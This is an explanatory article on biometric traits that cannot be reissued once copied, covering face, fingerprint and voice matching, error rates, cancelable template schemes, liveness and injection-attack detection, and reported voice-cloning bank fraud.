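# Identity signals that cannot be reissued: what happens after a voice, face or behavioural fingerprint is compromised

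## What an irrevocable identity signal is, and what can be stolen

Biometric recognition is the automatic recognition of people by their bodies or habits. A phone checks its owner's face or fingerprint before it unlocks, a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo, and some telephone services recognise callers by voice. In each case the trait serves the same purpose as a password. But a person whose fingerprint is stolen from a database cannot replace it with a new one, as they could a password.

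An irrevocable identity signal is any trait used to recognise a person, an AI agent or an AI model that its holder cannot replace once somebody has copied it. How much harm a copy does depends on exactly what the thief has, which depends on how the matching software works.

### From capture to decision

Face recognition is the best documented case. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. At enrolment, when the system first captures the trait, a camera takes a photo. The detector finds the face, often rotates and centres it, and shrinks it to a square, typically between 112 and 256 pixels on a side. The feature extractor, a neural network, then turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding, which the system stores. Developers train the network on labelled photos of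 tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, until it produces similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people.

When the person comes back, the camera takes a new photo and the same network computes a new template. The comparator, usually a simple piece of code, calculates a similarity score between the new template and the stored one, for example by treating each as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measuring the angle between them. The score counts as a match if it is at or above a threshold that the system's owner set in advance. Fingerprint, voice and iris matchers work in broadly the same way, with other sensors and features.

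A password has to be identical to the one on file, but no two photos of a face are identical, so a face matcher can only test whether they are similar enough. Developers choose their own scales for the similarity score, and the National Academies mention one that runs to 19,000, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two faces belong to one person.

*Facial Recognition Technology* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) distinguishes two uses of matchers by the number of comparisons. In one-to-one verification, a person claims to be X, and the software compares the new template with X's. In one-to-many identification, the software searches a whole database, or gallery, without a claimed identity, for whoever the face might belong to.

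### Two error rates, and a search of a million

A matcher's false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts as a match, and its false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how these rates are measured at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition. For the FMR, testers run the algorithm on pairs of photos of different people of the same sex, age and ethnicity, then divide the number of scores at or above the threshold for a match by the number of pairs. For the FNMR, they use pairs in which both photos show the same person and count the scores below the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

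Current algorithms do well on both. An entry that ranked 112th among more than 350 on border-crossing photos had an FNMR of about 1.1% at an FMR of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The official US standard for logging in to government services is much less strict. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group and recommends an FNMR under 5%.

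A false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 is reasonable for verification, where a random stranger gets a few tries at one account, but far too high for a large search. If software compares a new face with each of a million templates in a gallery, a single search for someone who is not in the gallery will produce 100 false matches on average.

The 100 is the expected number of false matches per search. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where N is the size of the gallery. With these numbers, that chance is effectively 100%. At an FMR of one in a million, it is still about 63%. Bringing it down to 1% requires an FMR of about 1 in 100 million.

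The formula assumes that errors on different templates are independent, as *A Framework for the Security and Privacy of Biometric System Constructions* (2024) states explicitly. Real galleries can violate this assumption because they contain relatives, and identical twins almost always score as matches. The formula also applies only to software that searches by making N separate comparisons. According to NIST, most software does this, but a significant minority does not, and some algorithms hold the false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows.

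Some traits work better than others for searching large databases. Iris recognition software counts the fraction of bits on which two iris codes disagree, so a lower threshold is stricter. The University of Cambridge's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* lists odds of a false match of 1 in 4 million at a threshold of 0.33 and 1 in 13 billion at 0.29. A small change in the threshold therefore makes false matches rare enough to search a national database. This works less well for faces, because a stricter threshold soon begins to reject people who are in the database.

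All of these figures describe impostors by chance, strangers who make no effort and happen to look alike. They don't cover a person who holds a copy of the trait. Temoshok and colleagues allow biometrics only a limited role partly because the FMR "does not account for active impersonation attacks". If someone holds a good photo of the account holder up to a camera with no further safeguards, the comparator treats it as another picture of the right person. If the copy is as good as a fresh capture, its chance of being accepted is closer to one minus the FNMR, or about 99% for the 112th-ranked algorithm above. Making the matcher more accurate does not help, because much of its accuracy comes from ignoring differences of lighting, angle and image quality.

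### The trait, the template and the channel

A thief can copy the trait itself, take the stored template, or break into the connection between the sensor and the matcher. The victim has different options in each case.

A biometric trait is often easy to copy. Temoshok and colleagues do not regard biometric characteristics as secrets, because anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on what they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris. The owner cannot replace a copied trait but can change how much depends on it, by enrolling one of their nine other fingers, switching from face to fingerprint, or going back to a password or a security key. Temoshok and colleagues require services to offer a non-biometric alternative at all times. The service can also start testing whether the sensor sees a live person.

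A stolen template is a list of numbers rather than a picture, but the National Academies warn that templates are generally reversible. With some difficulty, an attacker can turn one back into something that resembles the original face, and a template can also reveal facts such as a person's sex. Stealing a template can therefore expose the trait itself. The service can still replace the template, though not the face, because the template depends on the software as well as on the person. If the service changes the network or applies a new distortion, it can enrol the same face again and get a list that no longer resembles the stolen one. Temoshok and colleagues accept that such protection schemes can make biometrics revocable but add that few are available.

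The channel runs from the camera or microphone to the software that makes the decision. An attacker who controls it can carry out an injection attack, feeding in forged or recorded video without having to put anything fake in front of the camera. The channel is ordinary equipment, so the operator can repair it by issuing new encryption keys, patching the app, or swapping the sensor for one that proves its identity before it sends anything. Temoshok and colleagues require services that compare biometrics centrally to authenticate the sensor, or the device that contains it, before capture and to send the data over a protected connection. But if the attacker also copied images or templates as they passed through, repairing the channel does not recover them, and the attacker still has a copy of the victim's trait.

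### Why the steps that rescue a password fail for a face

Revoking a credential makes it worthless so that a new one can replace it. For passwords, Temoshok and colleagues describe roughly the following procedure.

1. Evidence of a compromise turns up, for instance the password appears in a breach. The service must then force a change.
2. The service invalidates the old password, which means it removes the link between that password and the account.
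3. The owner proves who they are by another route, such as a second login method, a recovery code, or a repeat of the original identity check.
4. The owner chooses a new password. The service checks it against a list of common and compromised ones, and stores it only in scrambled form, as a salted hash, which is very costly to turn back into the password.

Once a stolen password has been changed, it no longer works at that service. Certificates can also be cancelled and replaced. A certificate is a signed file in which an issuer vouches that a public key belongs to a named holder, who keeps the matching private key. If the private key leaks, the issuer adds the certificate to a revocation list that other services check, the holder generates a new pair of keys, and the issuer signs a new certificate for the new public key.

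With a face, the first step is already difficult, because a photo taken across a street leaves no entry in anyone's log. The service can still complete the second and third steps by deleting the template and checking the owner's passport again. But the owner has no new face to supply. Given the same face, the same network computes a template close to the old one, because its developers trained it to do that. The thief's photo therefore scores as well as it did before, and so does the stolen template if the thief can get it to the comparator. The list of forbidden values makes this worse, because a service that refused everything close to the compromised face would shut out the owner as well as the thief.

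Ordinary hashing also can't protect stored face templates. It works for passwords because the owner types exactly the same characters each time. Changing one character produces an entirely different hash, so a hash of a face template would never match the next day's photo. A breached template file is thus more useful to a thief than a properly hashed password file of the same size.

The findings that open the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) contrast biometrics with Social Security numbers, which a person can change, and state that "once compromised, the individual has no recourse". The Act does let people sue, for at least $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. The legislators thought a technical remedy was missing, and the duties they imposed fit that belief because they apply before any leak. A company needs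 written consent to collect a fingerprint, voiceprint, iris or retina scan, or scan of hand or face geometry. It must destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The definition excludes photographs, although most copies of a face are made by photographing it.

Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025) dispute the legislators' premise in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, quoting the Illinois finding as an example of a misunderstanding. They argue that a thief who breaches a face recognition system gets a template, which the operator can revoke and replace, and that a leak of face images is less pressing because most people's faces are already online. They concede that systems with revocable templates still need to detect someone holding up a photo. The two sides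 are mostly discussing different thefts. The Illinois finding is too pessimistic about stolen templates, at least where a system's builders planned for replacement, but it still holds for copied faces, and it is not reassuring that most faces are already public.

### Habits, agents and models

Behavioural traits raise the same problem. Temoshok and colleagues count typing rhythm, mouse movements, screen pressure, the angle at which someone holds a phone, and gait as biometrics alongside fingerprints and faces. Their guidelines let services update templates as habits drift, but this gradual change is not a way to reissue a stolen signal. A person can type oddly for a minute but cannot adopt and keep a new natural rhythm on request, let alone a separate one for every account. Copying these traits needs little access, since a street camera records how people walk and any program that receives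 keystrokes can record their timing. Neither gait nor typing rhythm is on the Illinois list.

Software can now have similar signals. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, may be recognisable by the order and timing of its actions. A model may be recognisable by quirks in its outputs or by patterns in its weights, the numbers set during training. Their behaviour is less fixed than a face, because a developer can retrain a model or change an agent's instructions. But anyone who obtains the weights can run an exact duplicate of the model, which is a far closer copy than a photograph is of a person. An agent can also carry a key that its issuer can cancel, which raises the question of whether its behaviour should count as identification at all.

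Engineers disagree about how to recover after someone copies a trait. Some would reissue the stored template so that the stolen one no longer matches. Others assume that faces, voices and prints are already public, and rely on checking that a live person is in front of the sensor. Others would use the trait only to unlock a cryptographic key, which the service can cancel and replace.

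## The case for reissuing the stored template

When a bank learns that a card number has been stolen, it cancels the number and issues another for the same account. Bolle, Connell and Ratha, in their IBM patent *System and method for distorting a biometric for transactions with enhanced security*, wanted to make the same repair possible for fingerprints and faces. The service distorts the trait in a repeatable way, stores only the distorted version, and switches to a different distortion if that version is stolen. They called this cancelable biometrics. Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001) presented their work to a research audience in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*.

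Supporters of reissuing templates argue that a breach need not be permanent, because the service chooses the form in which it stores face data.

The same patent addresses a problem that exists before any theft. People enrol the same finger at the office, at the bank and on a laptop, so a copy stolen from the least secure system works on the others. Anyone who holds two of the databases can also match the records and track a person across them. If each service applies its own distortion, a template from the office will not work at the bank.

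### The properties a protected template needs

ISO/IEC 24745, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), is an international standard that defines these aims. A transform is irreversible if nobody can learn anything about the original biometric data from its output. Two protected templates are unlinkable if nobody can connect them with each other or with the person they came from. Renewability means that a service can make many unlinkable templates from the same person, each of which can still be used to recognise that person. Revocability is the ability to permanently stop a particular template from verifying successfully, for instance by putting it on a revocation list.

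The remaining requirement is that adding the protection should not make recognition less accurate. In *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025), Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues take this requirement from a companion standard on testing.

Ratha (2010), in *Performance evaluation of cancelable biometrics*, wrote the requirements as four conditions on a transform T. D is the distance between two templates, and the matcher accepts any pair closer than a threshold t.

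- Strangers stay apart: if D(x₁, x₂) > t, then D(T(x₁), T(x₂)) > t.
- Samples of one person stay close: if D(x₁, x₂) < t, then D(T(x₁), T(x₂)) < t.
- The original does not match its own transform: D(x, T(x)) > t.
- Two transforms of one person do not match each other: D(T₁(x), T₂(x)) > t.

The first two conditions make irreversibility harder to achieve. A distorted template that still separates one person from a million strangers must retain a lot of information about that person, and an attacker who knows the distortion can learn some of it. The standard's "any information" requirement, read literally, therefore cannot be met once the distortion leaks. *A survey on biometric cryptosystems and cancelable biometrics* (Rathgeb and Uhl, 2011) requires instead that reconstructing the original template be computationally hard, a weaker test that designers can hope to pass.

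### Why hashing and ordinary encryption fall short

A hash of a face template never matches the hash of one made from the next day's photo, because cryptographic hash functions are designed to exaggerate small differences (Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2021, *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems*).

Rounding the numbers before hashing them hides many small changes, but the hash still changes if even one number lands in a different bin. Suppose the bins are wide enough that each of a template's 512 numbers has only a 1% chance of changing bins by the next day. If the numbers vary independently, the chance that all 512 stay in the same bins is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%, so the owner gets in roughly once in 170 attempts. Wider bins would let the owner in more often, but more strangers' templates would also round to the same values.

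Ordinary encryption exposes the template at every login, as Rathgeb and Uhl point out, because the service has to decrypt it for comparison. ISO/IEC therefore do not count a template as a protected identifier if the system must decrypt it first.

### Distorting the trait

The IBM researchers' own method works on pictures and recordings as well as on templates. For a fingerprint it goes roughly like this.

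1. The service chooses a distortion for the new user, at random or from something the user types, and records it in a database or on a smart card.
2. The software lines the print up, using two landmarks in the ridge pattern called the core and the delta, so that the print sits in the same position every time.
3. It divides the image into squares and moves the contents of each square somewhere else. Some squares share a destination, so two ridge endings from different parts of the finger can land side by side, and nobody looking at the result can tell which came from where.
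4. The service stores the distorted print in a second database. At the next visit it applies the same distortion to the new scan and compares the two distorted prints.

Step 3 makes the distortion non-invertible. With a plain reshuffle, a thief who learned the order could put the squares back.

Bolle and colleagues sketch equivalent methods for other traits. Software can stretch the frequency bands of a voice unevenly, or cut a recording into segments, shuffle them and reverse a few. It can change the width of a face or the distance between the eyes, as long as the result stays symmetrical and plausible. Existing matching software can process a distorted print or face that still resembles a real one, so an operator need not replace the software.

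Fingerprints and faces need careful alignment, unlike voices, because time and frequency have fixed scales. If a fingerprint scan is slightly crooked, a ridge ending can fall in the wrong square, and the distortion then moves it to the wrong side of the image.

After a breach, the service deletes the distorted print, chooses another distortion and scans the finger again. In *Generating cancelable fingerprint templates*, Ratha and co-authors claimed that each user could have as many identifiers as needed, each made with a new transformation "key". The owner has to return for the new scan because a service that kept only an irreversible template has no original to distort again. Keeping originals in a vault for that purpose would recreate the database that the method is meant to eliminate.

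### BioHashing: a random projection with a token

BioHashing applies the idea to a face template, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from a face. Each user has a token, a secret number kept on a card, on a phone or in the service's own records. *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The token determines a random matrix whose rows are at right angles to each other. The software multiplies the template by this matrix, turns each number in the result into a 1 or a 0, and stores the bits. To compare two protected templates, it counts the positions where their bits differ.

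In a simplified example, the face template at enrolment is (0.7, −0.1, 0.5, −0.5), and the next day's photo gives (0.6, −0.2, 0.6, −0.4). Each row of the token's matrix is a set of plus and minus signs that determines which numbers the software adds and which it subtracts, though a real matrix holds random fractions. The software records a positive sum as 1 and a negative sum as 0.

| Token | Signs | Sum at enrolment | Sum next day | Bit |
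|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + + + + | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A | − + − + | −1.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
| A | + + − − | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A | − + + − | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | + + + − | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 |
| B | − − + − | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | − + − − | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0 |
| B | + − − − | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

With token A, the face becomes 1011 on both days, even though every number in the template changed. If someone steals the database, the service deletes 1011, cancels token A, issues token B, photographs the owner again and stores 1101. The stolen string matches the new one in two of four positions, as expected by chance. In a real system with 512 independent bits, unrelated strings match in about 256 positions, give or take a dozen, so a threshold can cleanly separate them from strings made from the same face with the same token.

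If the angle between two templates is θ degrees, each random row of the projection gives them different bits with probability θ/180, so similar faces stay similar. Two photos of one person that are 36 degrees apart differ in about 20% of their bits, and photos of two strangers 90 degrees apart differ in about half. With different tokens, the expected difference is half for any two photos, even of the same person.

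Rounding to bits hides the face because many different templates produce the same bits. Ratha showed that without rounding, anyone who holds the matrix can reverse the multiplication and recover the template. But rounding also gives an attacker who guesses at random more inputs that will work.

How much reissuing helps depends on where the token is stored. If the owner carries it on a card, a thief with a good photo still lacks token B. If the server keeps it and applies it to whoever claims the account, it also applies token B to a thief who holds that photo up to the camera. Reissuing then repairs the damage from a database theft but doesn't protect against a copied face.

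### Fuzzy commitment: binding a key to a noisy trait

In 1999 the cryptographers Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg proposed fuzzy commitment, which uses the trait to hide a random key. An error-correcting code, the technique that lets a scratched CD play, corrects for differences between one capture of the trait and the next.

1. At enrolment the software reduces the trait to the bits 101100.
2. It draws a random two-bit key, 10, and writes each bit three times to get a codeword, 111000.
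3. It marks the positions where trait and codeword differ, 010100. The service stores this difference and a hash of the codeword, and discards the trait, the key and the codeword.
4. The next day the trait reads 100100, with one bit wrong. The software flips the positions marked in the stored difference and gets 110000.
5. Each group of three takes a majority vote. The group 110 becomes 111 and the group 000 stays as it is, which restores 111000. Its hash equals the stored hash, so the software accepts the owner and recovers the key.

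A stranger whose trait reads 010110 gets 000010. The vote turns this into 000000, whose hash does not match the stored one. To reissue, the service draws a new key, say 01, which gives the codeword 000111. It then stores the difference, 101011, with a new hash.

The hash works here because the software applies it to the codeword, which is recovered exactly, and never to the noisy trait. According to Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, the code should restore the codeword whenever the new sample is close enough to the enrolled one.

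In the miniature example, six bits of trait protect only two bits of key, and a thief could hash all four codewords in an instant. Real schemes face the same tradeoff, because bits used to tolerate errors can't be used to lengthen the key. Rathgeb and Uhl report a system that bound a 140-bit key to a 2,048-bit iris code, which its developers tested on 700 images of 70 people. Irises suit the method because an iris code is already a string of bits, and the software can correct for a tilted head by shifting the string. Face templates are lists of fractions, so developers must first convert them to bits, which loses detail.

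Rathgeb and Uhl found that key-binding schemes generally recognise people noticeably less accurately than ordinary matchers. The system no longer has access to the enrolled template, so it cannot align the new sample with it, and the coarse conversion to bits leaves less room to tune the threshold. There are also doubts about secrecy. Stragapede and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke the irreversibility or unlinkability of some hash-based schemes.

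### Learned protection and encrypted matching

Some researchers train a neural network to protect the template. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel distinguish networks that learn to produce a template chosen in advance from networks that learn the template itself during training. In the first kind, the developer assigns each person a random string of bits and trains the network to output that string for every photo of that person. Since the output is meant to be exact, the service can store an ordinary hash of it. To reissue the template, the developer assigns a new string and retrains the network.

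Stragapede and colleagues rejected learned template protection for their system partly because renewing templates looked hard and it was unclear whether a network could take in new people without retraining. They also wanted to assume that a thief has the whole network, and they found no thorough study of what the thief could then learn from its inner layers.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Comparing two faces is mostly simple arithmetic. When the templates are scaled to a standard length, the similarity score is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The service stores the enrolled template encrypted, and the phone or camera encrypts the new one. The server multiplies and adds the ciphertexts to get an encrypted score. Only the holder of the secret key can decrypt that score and check it against the threshold,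 and the server never has access to an unencrypted template.

In principle this loses no accuracy, because the decrypted score equals the score an unprotected system would compute. But the arithmetic is slow, and developers speed it up by rounding or shortening the templates, which loses some accuracy. Melzi and colleagues mention a combination of homomorphic encryption and a cancelable scheme that ran about seven times faster than encryption alone.

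Encryption protects the templates only as long as the key stays secret. If a thief copies only the ciphertexts, the operator can decrypt them, encrypt them again under a new key and delete the old set, without photographing anyone again. A thief who also has the key can read every template as if it had never been encrypted.

### What recent systems give up in accuracy

Melzi and colleagues tested BioHashing and two related schemes, MLP Hashing and Index-of-Maximum Hashing, on 6,000 people, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups, with three photos each. MLP Hashing passes the template through a small neural network whose random weights are generated from the user's key. Index-of-Maximum Hashing makes several random projections at a time and records only which one gave the largest value. The researchers ran every test twice, once with a separate secret key for each person and once with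 a single key for everybody, which simulates a thief having stolen the key.

With secret keys, BioHashing recognised people better than the same templates did without it. Ratha had explained this effect in 2010. In IBM's fingerprint test, a matcher that compared small patches of the print accepted 62% of genuine users at a false match rate of 0.01%. When each person had a separate transform, it accepted 100% of genuine users and no impostors, because the key also helped to identify people. Ratha noted that performance returns to its original level when everybody shares one key. The stolen-key test therefore gives a fair estimate of how protection affects accuracy. In that test, Melzi and colleagues found that BioHashing did not change recognition performance.

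In the same test, software guessing people's sex and ethnicity from the protected templates did no better than chance (50% and 33%) when the key was secret. When the key was known, it guessed sex correctly for 87% of BioHashed templates and ethnicity for 79%. The figures were 76% and 66% for MLP Hashing, and 70% and 54% for Index-of-Maximum Hashing. Once the key is known, none of the three methods is irreversible in the strict sense of the standard. The paper's remedy is to remove the template components most closely linked to sex, age and ethnicity before hashing, which lowered the software's accuracy when the key was stolen.

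Aid agencies have more reason than most to plan for a stolen device. Stragapede and colleagues, from the biometrics organisation Simprints, the Swiss research institute Idiap and the International Committee of the Red Cross, designed a system for handing out food, medicine and blankets where people often have no papers. It has to run on cheap phones with no internet connection, and staff must be able to replace the templates if a phone goes missing. The designers assumed that whoever takes the phone gets everything on it, including any secrets, so they ruled out homomorphic encryption, which needs a secret key. They also rejected hashing because it was likely to reduce accuracy.

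They chose PolyProtect, which Krivokuća Hahn, one of the paper's co-authors, had developed earlier with Marcel. It takes seven consecutive numbers from a face template of 512, raises each to a different power, multiplies each by a whole number between −100 and 100, and adds up the results:

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₇v₇^e₇

Each user has their own secret multipliers c and powers e, and the powers are the numbers 1 to 7 in a random order. The software repeats the calculation along the template, either on seven new numbers each time, which leaves 74 values to store, or on groups that overlap by up to six numbers, which leaves up to 506. An attacker who knows all the secrets has 512 unknowns and one equation per stored value, so more overlap makes the template easier to solve for.

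The researchers tested this on photos of 942 people from a field project in Ethiopia, with two photos of each person taken on low-end phones. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the system accepted at a false match rate of 0.01%, and the share of templates that an attacker holding the secrets could rebuild well enough to pass.

| Overlap | Accepted, secrets safe | Accepted, secrets stolen | Templates rebuilt |
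|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.27% | – | – |
| 0 | 93.40% | 87.54% | 0% |
| 2 | 94.78% | 90.74% | 0% |
| 4 | 95.65% | 91.95% | 0% |
| 5 | 95.97% | 93.36% | 0.83% |
| 6 | 96.39% | 94.20% | 98.20% |

An overlap of 4 looks like a sensible compromise. After a theft, the system rejects about 2.3 more genuine pairs per hundred than an unprotected system would, but once staff have reissued the secrets it should do slightly better than the unprotected one. However, those zeros apply to a thief with one protected template per person. Repeated reissues would let a thief collect several versions, giving them more equations to work with.

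Searching the whole database is harder because the person does not say who they are, so the phone has to transform the new photo with every enrolled person's secrets. At an overlap of 4, the right person ranked first in 96.47% of searches, compared with 98.09% without protection.

The system did well on unlinkability. On a scale from 0 (nobody can link two templates of the same person) to 1 (anybody can), the unprotected face templates scored 0.757 and the protected ones scored less than 0.08.

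The fingerprint results need more caution. On prints from 119 people in Ghana, where dirt and dust often built up on the scanners, the unprotected matcher had an equal error rate (the point where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) of about 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With PolyProtect the rate fell to between 6% and 7%, and Stragapede and colleagues suggest that such a gain could be very valuable in the field. When the secrets were stolen, the rate went back to about 40%, because recognition had depended almost entirely on the secrets rather than the fingerprints.

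Chekole, Halim and colleagues (2026) object in *BlowLive* that most cancelable schemes replace a key but leave the trait behind it unchanged. They add a trait that the owner can change. The user blows on a phone for a few seconds while the front camera takes a picture. Neural networks turn the sound and the face into lists of numbers, which the software reduces to bits. A fuzzy extractor, a relative of fuzzy commitment, then derives a cryptographic key from the bits and a random secret. To reissue the key, the service draws a new random secret, which took 0.13 milliseconds on a laptop. To reissue the template as well, the user learns to blow differently.

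A test on 50 people reported 99.56% accuracy for blowing alone, but accuracy overstates how well a system like this works. The published error rates are consistent with a test that had 49 impostor comparisons for every genuine one, where a system that rejected everybody would score 98%. The 99.56% accuracy came with false rejection rates of 7.6% at one setting and 14.4% at another. A looser threshold accepted every genuine user and 0.93% of impostors. Face and blowing combined made no errors at the loosest setting, but neither did the face alone, so the main benefit of adding blowing is that it can be replaced.

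The idea that a user could replace a compromised breath template by blowing differently is untested. Chekole and colleagues argue for it from the design and report no trial in which participants switched to a new way of blowing. The network may recognise a person's breath however they blow, in which case a new pattern would give a template close to the old one. Or it may recognise the gesture, which the user could change as easily as a password but other people might learn to imitate.

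### Why few services use it

In 2005 the Honolulu Advertiser described IBM's method and reported that an iris-recognition vendor, Iridian Technologies, said it already offered a cancelable system. Two decades later, Temoshok and colleagues at NIST still found that the availability of such solutions was limited. Biometric Update's *Researchers warn biometric template protection still not adopted by industry* reported in January 2026 that Krivokuća Hahn, Marcel and their co-editors on the *Handbook of Biometric Template Protection* had offered three explanations for this.

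Many organisations that deploy biometrics do not see why the data need special protection, or have no incentive to provide it. The lack of incentive is plausible, since the operator pays for the extra engineering while the people whose biometrics leak bear most of the loss. Privacy law shifts part of that loss back to the operator, and Biometric Update credits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation with renewing interest in protecting biometric data.

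Others prefer to stay with conventional encryption, which engineers know well and which protects the data on a stolen disk. The editors consider it unsuitable for templates, along with hashing, smart cards and trusted execution environments (sealed-off areas of a processor), largely because biometric measurements are noisy. Noise is a good argument against hashing but a weaker one against smart cards and trusted execution environments, which keep the template out of reach and can compare it in the ordinary way.

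The editors' remaining explanation is doubt about how robust the newer methods are and how to evaluate them, and the published research supports this. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel's summary of face protection methods has 40 entries, of which 39 include a test of recognition accuracy but only eight include an experiment on unlinkability. For the rest, the developers argued from theory, mentioned that their templates were renewable, or did not address unlinkability. The survey also found that outsiders would struggle to repeat most of the results, because code and data were seldom public. Buyers therefore have little evidence of how well a scheme would work after a breach.

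Reissuing a template under most of these schemes means getting the owner back in front of a camera or scanner, which is easy for a phone app but a great deal of work for a national identity programme. Homomorphic encryption avoids this as long as the key is safe, and Biometric Update reports that Norway's banking industry is testing a version from the company Mobai.

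## The case for treating traits as public and checking for a live person

Reissuing a template doesn't stop a thief from using a photograph taken in the street. People who prefer liveness checks therefore assume that a thief can already copy anyone's face or fingerprint, and they want a system that stays safe anyway.

Temoshok and colleagues state the premise in NIST's 2025 login guidelines: "Biometric characteristics do not constitute secrets." People's faces are online and they leave fingerprints on the things they touch, so a login that depends on nobody having a copy is unsafe even before a database leaks. If the service can establish that the matching face belongs to a live person in front of the sensor, a copy alone is not enough to log in, and another leak changes little.

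With this approach, after a theft nobody has to discover that a copy exists, which is the step that fails first for faces, and nobody has to enrol again. If an attacker finds a way past the check, the operator fixes the flaw with a software update that reaches every user at once, including people who never learned that a thief had their picture.

The claim that a leak changes little holds best for a person whom someone is already targeting, because finding one stranger's photo online takes minutes. Finding a million photos and matching each to an account takes a great deal of work, which an attacker with a stolen database can skip. Temoshok and colleagues also consider scale when they recommend comparing biometrics on the user's own device, because attackers can do more damage at a central system. Traits also differ in how public they are, and an iris is harder to copy than a face.

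### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

Presentation attack detection, usually called a liveness check, looks for signs that the sensor is being shown a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, distinguish passive checks, which analyse images the system has already captured, from active ones, which ask the user to blink or turn their head, for example.

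Injection attack detection tests whether the images came from the camera or from a program imitating one. NIST's guidelines let a service ask the phone for an attestation, a signed statement about its hardware and software, instead of authenticating the sensor.

A system can be good at detecting injected video and bad at detecting physical fakes, or the reverse. A photo held up to a genuine phone camera gets past any injection check, because the image really does come from that camera. A forged video fed into the system without passing through the camera gets past software that looks for paper, glass or silicone, because it involves none of them. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, does not cover injected video, so a product can comply fully and have no defence against injection.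 Assessors have started to close this gap. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, added injection detection to its criteria in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

### What ten tries are worth

NIST guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues require a liveness check for face recognition and recommend one for fingerprints and irises. They also recommend an "impostor attack presentation accept rate" below 0.07 in testing, meaning that fewer than 7% of attempts with a fake of the account holder, such as a mask, get past both the liveness check and the matcher.

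The guidelines also limit failed attempts. A system may allow five consecutive failures, or ten if it has a good liveness check. After that, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with a good liveness check, the system must switch the biometric off and offer another login method if the user has one.

If a fake gets through with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is the gallery-search formula with tries in place of templates. For a fake at the 0.07 ceiling, the chance of getting through at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

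| Impostor | Chance per try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger using their own face | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Someone with a fake of the owner | 7% | 30% | 52% | 99.9% |

Limits on repeated tries work well against strangers but much less well against someone with a good fake. The compulsory delays between the 10th try and the 100th total only about 45 minutes.

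Real tries are not independent, though. If a mask fails because its surface reflects light in the wrong way, it will probably fail again. In the extreme case, one fake in 14 always works and the others never do, so ten tries with the same fake succeed 7% of the time, the same as a single try. The true figure for ten tries should lie between 7% and 52%. The same dependence increases the risk across accounts, because a type of fake that works on one customer will probably work on the next.

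NIST also requires a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key, alongside any biometric, so the thief in this example would also need the owner's device. Temoshok and colleagues evidently do not think a liveness check is enough by itself. Their sentence about secrets is one of the reasons they give for restricting biometrics.

### Voice

Voice recognition over the phone has fared worst. In 2023 the Vice journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI-generated copy of his voice, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. The BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* describes a similar success with a cloned voice by the reporter Shari Vahl. Both journalists were attacking their own accounts, and a handful of successes does not give a success rate, especially as newsrooms have little reason to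 publish failed attempts. Still, a reporter working on a story should not be able to beat a bank's security, and voice cloning has improved since.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve audience that AI had defeated banks' voice ID protections, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. His claim is broader than a few reporters' tests can support.

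Britain's National Trading Standards found that criminals collect personal details through bogus "lifestyle survey" calls and use cloned voices to set up direct debits by phone, according to Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for*. Louise Baxter, head of the agency's scams team, told Which? in *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* that criminals now "trick legitimate systems into processing fraudulent payments". Because companies don't normally compare voiceprints before accepting a direct debit by phone, these cases are better evidence of how easily criminals obtain voices than of how often voice matchers fail.

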